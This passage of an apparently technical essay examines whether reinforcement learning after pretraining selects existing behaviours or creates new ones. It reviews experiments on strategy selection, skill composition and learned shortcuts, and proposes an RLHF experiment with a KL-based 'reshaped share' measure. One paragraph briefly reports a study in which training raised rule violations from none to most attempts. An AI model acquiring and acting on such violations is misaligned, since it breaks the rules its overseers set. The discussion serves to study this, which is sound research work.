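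Even the rarest switch in these games appeared in the corpus. Other studies control whether the pretraining data contained a strategy, only its components, or neither.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked solutions, each with a recognisable format: short Python programs from the TinyGSM dataset, another style of code, and ordinary prose. They then trained the models with PPO on school maths problems, rewarding correct answers. In nearly every run, one format came to dominate the models' answers within the first pass through the problems.

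The format that was most common at first did not always become dominant. One small model began with 28% of its solutions in the TinyGSM format and 62% in the other code format, but ended up using TinyGSM almost exclusively. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the other code format in pretraining, the initial proportions stayed similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but the other format became dominant and the final model was less accurate as a result.

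Every winning format came from pretraining, as the selection account predicts. But one format's takeover doesn't fit the formula for the ideal RLHF policy, which keeps equally rewarded responses to a prompt in their original ratio. Suppose that, on one question, the model uses two formats 28% and 62% of the time, and they are right 20% and 10% of the time. Correct solutions in the two formats then make up 5.6% and 6.2% of all responses. With a weak KL penalty, the ideal policy would use the first format about 47% of the time and the second about 53%. A model that abandons either format has still selected an existing one, but the reward alone doesn't explain why it dropped the other entirely.

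Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a more flexible kind of selection. They controlled the SFT data but not the pretraining data, and used unfamiliar problems to limit what Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could draw on. The problems involve arithmetic in a number system with 11 elements and scrambled names. In some, the model must find the result of a series of operations, which suits a forward strategy. In others, it must find the starting number from the result, which suits a backward strategy.

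They taught the model one or both strategies on problems of two to five steps. They then ran GRPO on problems of either the same length or six to nine steps. The table gives accuracy on the longer problems:

| Strategies in the SFT data | After SFT | After GRPO on 2–5 steps | After GRPO on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
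| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model with both strategies learned to use the right one for each problem within about 40 training steps. Models with only one strategy never acquired the other. However, the backward-only model improved from 39% to 96% on the problems that suited its strategy, so reinforcement learning also made an existing strategy much more reliable.

Selection seems to account for roughly half of the rise from 47.0% to 95.7% that Krishnamurthy and colleagues report, although they call it the main source of improvement. The model with both strategies would have scored about 70% if it had always chosen the right strategy and carried out each one as well as the single-strategy models did after SFT. Most of the remaining improvement came later and more slowly, and only when the training problems were harder than those in SFT.

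### Combining skills

A model may have every skill a task requires without having combined them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model to predict what various functions do to a string of letters. Reinforcement learning then taught it to predict the result of applying two functions in turn, including pairs it had not practised. The ability extended to longer chains of functions and to a different task whose basic skills the model already had. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. Yuan and colleagues add in a blog post that reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them.

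In contrast, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that their model learned to solve chains of three to five problems only if the SFT data had included chains of two. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues rewarded simple combinations, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with longer ones, which their model may never have completed. Estimating the expected number of successful groups in both experiments would test this explanation.

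In some experiments where reinforcement learning appears to teach a model to combine skills, the model may already have been combining them fairly often. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented biographies. Some questions required memorised facts, some required facts in the prompt, and composite questions required both. SFT on composite questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar kinds of question but 18% on those involving an unfamiliar relation. Reinforcement learning generalised much better, but only after SFT on each skill separately. That SFT alone had already brought accuracy on composite questions to between 24% and 35%, so reinforcement learning had plenty of successful combinations to select.

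Other experiments also suggest that the training problems should require combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports large gains on separate maths skills but little improvement on problems that combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also helps with the individual skills, but training on individual skills helps with combined tasks much less reliably. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked problems did better on chains of three than models trained on single problems. Accuracy was 69% instead of 40% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 78% instead of 58% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

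The structure of a solution also affects when a model learns it. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned solutions that split the work evenly between two subtasks before it learned long, lopsided ones.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate moving objects. Its success rate jumped at about step 200. The trained model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined familiar features in new ways, compared with almost none before, but it still failed on qualitatively new motion. A rare behaviour that grows by the plain policy gradient would produce the same jump, so the jump doesn't show that the model invented anything at step 200. The failure on new kinds of motion is more informative, since it suggests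 a limit to what the model could assemble.

The best evidence that training can build a new procedure comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained a model on a string-rewriting game in which each step applied or reversed a single rule. They then used GRPO to reward it for reducing a long string to the right symbol within 256 tokens. Solving a hard problem one step at a time takes more tokens than this.

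The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. If the problems were equally difficult, that would put its success rate below about one in 11,000. After training, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, using valid shortcuts that merged several steps into one. The pretraining data contained none. The shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single steps by about 12,500.

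With a higher token limit, the pretrained model might have reached some of the answers the slow way. Training therefore added the shortcut, but not necessarily the ability to find the answer. A replication with Qwen3-4B makes it less likely that the model had just memorised particular strings. Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logic circuits, and on 7 of 9 test circuits it correctly used one kind of shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required.

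Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy by imitation on the model's own successful responses. The copy improved faster at first but then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. This is the nearest existing comparison between reinforcement learning and pure selection, but it is imperfect because the copy imitated every mistake in a successful response, while GRPO also learned from failures.

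The arrangement of the pretraining data also mattered. Two sets contained about the same proportion of reduction steps, but in one the steps more often followed each other in chains. Shortcuts spread much more readily in the model pretrained on that set. Counting how often a component appears in pretraining would not reveal this difference.

### How much exposure is enough?

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained 100-million-parameter models on synthetic maths problems that took 2 to 10 operations. They counted a solution only if every step was correct. On problems of familiar length, GRPO raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve beforehand, raised pass@128 even on problems with 15 to 20. Training on problems with 17 to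 20 operations taught the model little.

Zhang and colleagues describe the gains on the longest problems as going beyond the base model, whose pass@128 on them was near zero. But 128 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3%. The researchers also tested at a lower sampling temperature than they used in training, which tends to make rare solutions rarer.

They then varied how often pretraining used a second setting for the same arithmetic, such as a school instead of a zoo. The examples in the second setting were all short, with two operations. When these made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, reinforcement learning did not extend long solutions to the second setting, even though half of its problems used that setting. At 1%, it did. The share needed does not seem to be fixed, because in another experiment 0.1% was enough when the examples included problems of every length. The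 skill then transferred substantially even if reinforcement learning never used the second setting.

The evidence that a behaviour was absent from the starting model is weaker for harmful behaviour. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) separates violations that training makes more common from those that the starting model never showed. In nine cases, violations rose from 0 of 36 attempts before training to 32 of 36 after it. But 36 attempts without a violation are compatible with a rate of about 8%. The nine cases were also selected from a set of 12 because they had shown no violations in four attempts each, so a fresh set of attempts might well have found some.

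### A proposed experiment

Nearly all of these studies reward correct answers or task success. An experiment on RLHF should use a behaviour that people might prefer, such as pointing out a false assumption in a question. If a story has Ana moving to Turku and a user asks why she moved to Lund, the model should correct the mistake and then answer the question the user presumably meant.

Researchers could write several versions of a corpus in simple English about invented people and towns, so that no examples leak in from elsewhere. In most dialogues, the response would go along with a false assumption. It would correct the assumption in 0, 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of dialogues, depending on the version. Some versions would also include the two components of such a correction in other contexts, through exercises that label statements true or false and conversations in which people politely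 correct each other's spelling. Other versions would leave these out.

Testing five frequencies, each with and without the components, requires ten corpora. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the outcome of many runs near the threshold depends on chance, so each corpus needs about ten models with different random seeds. Tuning each of the 100 models by SFT, DPO and on-policy RLHF gives 300 runs. This is feasible with models of 10 to 100 million parameters, since their study included 1,558 reinforcement learning runs at this scale.

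Simulated annotators would compare responses according to a known score, with some random disagreement. RLHF would use a reward model fitted to their choices, DPO would use pairs of responses from the base model, and SFT would use written demonstrations. All three methods would use the same prompts, and the researchers would keep a separate set of prompts for testing.

### Measuring the reshaped share

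The main comparison is between the tuned model and the best reweighting of the base model. Let $\pi_0$ be the base model, $\pi$ the tuned model and $r$ the score that training rewarded. For SFT, $r$ is the annotators' known score. The total change, averaged over test prompts, is $K = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. Let $\pi_\beta$ be the ideal RLHF policy for the score $r$ and penalty weight $\beta$, with $\pi_0$ as the reference model. The reshaped share is the part of the change that $\pi_\beta$ fails to explain even with the best choice of $\beta$:

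$$S = \frac{\min_\beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)}{K}$$

A very large $\beta$ gives back the base model, so $S$ lies between 0 and 1 if $\beta$ is fitted on the same prompts used to compute $S$. Researchers should instead choose $\beta$ on separate prompts, to avoid overstating how well the reweighting fits. $S$ can then exceed 1 if the reweighting predicts worse than the base model. The reward must be fixed, because every tuned model is an exact reweighting of the base model for some reward.

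The calculation doesn't require a list of every response, because

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]}{\beta} + \ln Z_\beta(x)$$

The first two terms on the right come from samples of the tuned model, and $Z_\beta(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over samples of the base model.

In the earlier invented example, a behaviour went from 0.1% of responses to 90%, which takes 5.9 nats. If the total change were 8 nats, the remaining 2.1 would give a reshaped share of 26%. But that remainder could be a change of wording rather than anything new. If the base model had 100 equally likely ways to word the behaviour and the tuned model always used one of them, this alone would add 4.1 nats. Researchers should therefore repeat the calculation with all wordings of a behaviour counted together, which would remove any part of the remainder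 that came from wording.

### What each account predicts

The clearest disagreement concerns on-policy RLHF:

| In pretraining | Selection account | Reshaping account |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rare, components present | It spreads more slowly the rarer it was, and the reshaped share is near zero | It may spread just as fast from a very low frequency, and the share is clearly above zero |
| Behaviour absent, components present | It stays absent | It appears, including on new prompts |
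| Both absent | It stays absent | It appears only if training can also build the components |

SFT should be able to teach the behaviour in every condition, because the demonstrations contain it. Researchers suspect that DPO moves probability to responses outside its training pairs. If so, DPO might leave a larger remainder than RLHF.

The experiment needs a control in which selection is the only possible source of change. Researchers could draw responses from the reweighted base model and train a fresh copy of the base model on them. The copy's reshaped share would show how much of the remainder comes from the network fitting its training data imperfectly, and only a share above that level would count as evidence for reshaping. The experiment also needs a test of the measure itself, because SFT on a behaviour missing from pretraining should give a large reshaped share, and the measure isn't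 working if it doesn't.

A run with random rewards would show what training does without useful feedback. Comparing versions of the corpus with the components close together and far apart would test the effect of arrangement that Abdulsalam and colleagues found. The experiment should also cover at least two model sizes, because Zhao and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model produced prose solutions while a smaller model with the same pretraining data produced short programs.

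These comparisons measure the result of training, so researchers should also try to block one route, as biochemists did with the beta-2 receptor. During RLHF, they could discard every response that contains the complete behaviour but keep rewarding responses that contain only one component of it. If the complete behaviour still becomes common in tests, training can't have selected it as a whole.

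### Results that would stay ambiguous

A low reshaped share wouldn't always support the ordinary selection account. In the earlier example of ten features, the change was an exact reweighting, so the reshaped share was zero, yet the complete response was far too rare to find by sampling the starting model. Researchers need to report the starting frequency along with the share, and decide in advance how frequent a response must be to count as accessible, such as one in 10,000. If the share is near zero but the starting frequency is far below that threshold, the result fits Li and Liu's definition of capability creation.

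Leaving a behaviour out of the corpus doesn't guarantee that the base model never produces it. A model that can spot errors and correct spelling may occasionally combine the two. The researchers should therefore group the results by how often the base model produces the behaviour. In a small world with fixed phrases, they can calculate this frequency exactly, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did. If they relied on sampling alone, they would need about 300,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 0.001% of responses.

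If RLHF fails to produce the behaviour, the run may have been too short. Calculating the expected number of successful groups would help check this, unless the starting frequency is zero. The share also describes only outputs. A model could produce reweighted responses through a new internal computation, so researchers would still have to compare the networks' circuits.

### Obstacles at frontier scale

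No developer is likely to pretrain a frontier model ten times with different data. Outsiders usually can't see the pretraining text, the reward model or the base model, and recent pretraining data may already contain chatbot responses. Developers also tune their models in several rounds with different rewards, so there is no single $r$ to put into the formula.

Sampling also gets harder when the change is large, because researchers need roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples from the base model for each prompt to estimate $Z_\beta$ reliably. For the ten-feature example, with a divergence of 17.6 nats, that is about 44 million samples. A program would have to check that many responses for the behaviour, and few behaviours in ordinary conversation are defined clearly enough for a program to recognise.

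Open models avoid the problem of secrecy but not the others. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried their games on OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published checkpoints from each stage of training. The final version won only 60% of ordinary games, and nearly all of its losses came from replies that weren't valid moves, so the researchers could not run the reinforcement learning experiment.

It would be cheaper for a developer to add harmless invented habits to a pretraining run it already plans, such as an unusual way to close a letter or a particular order for the steps of a recipe. Each habit would appear at a known frequency, and some would appear only as separate components. The developer could then reward the habits in a copy of the model and measure how each one spreads. The habits would have to differ enough that reinforcing one didn't teach the others, as happened with the keys and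 hammers. They also might not behave like refusals or deception, which are much more widespread in ordinary text.
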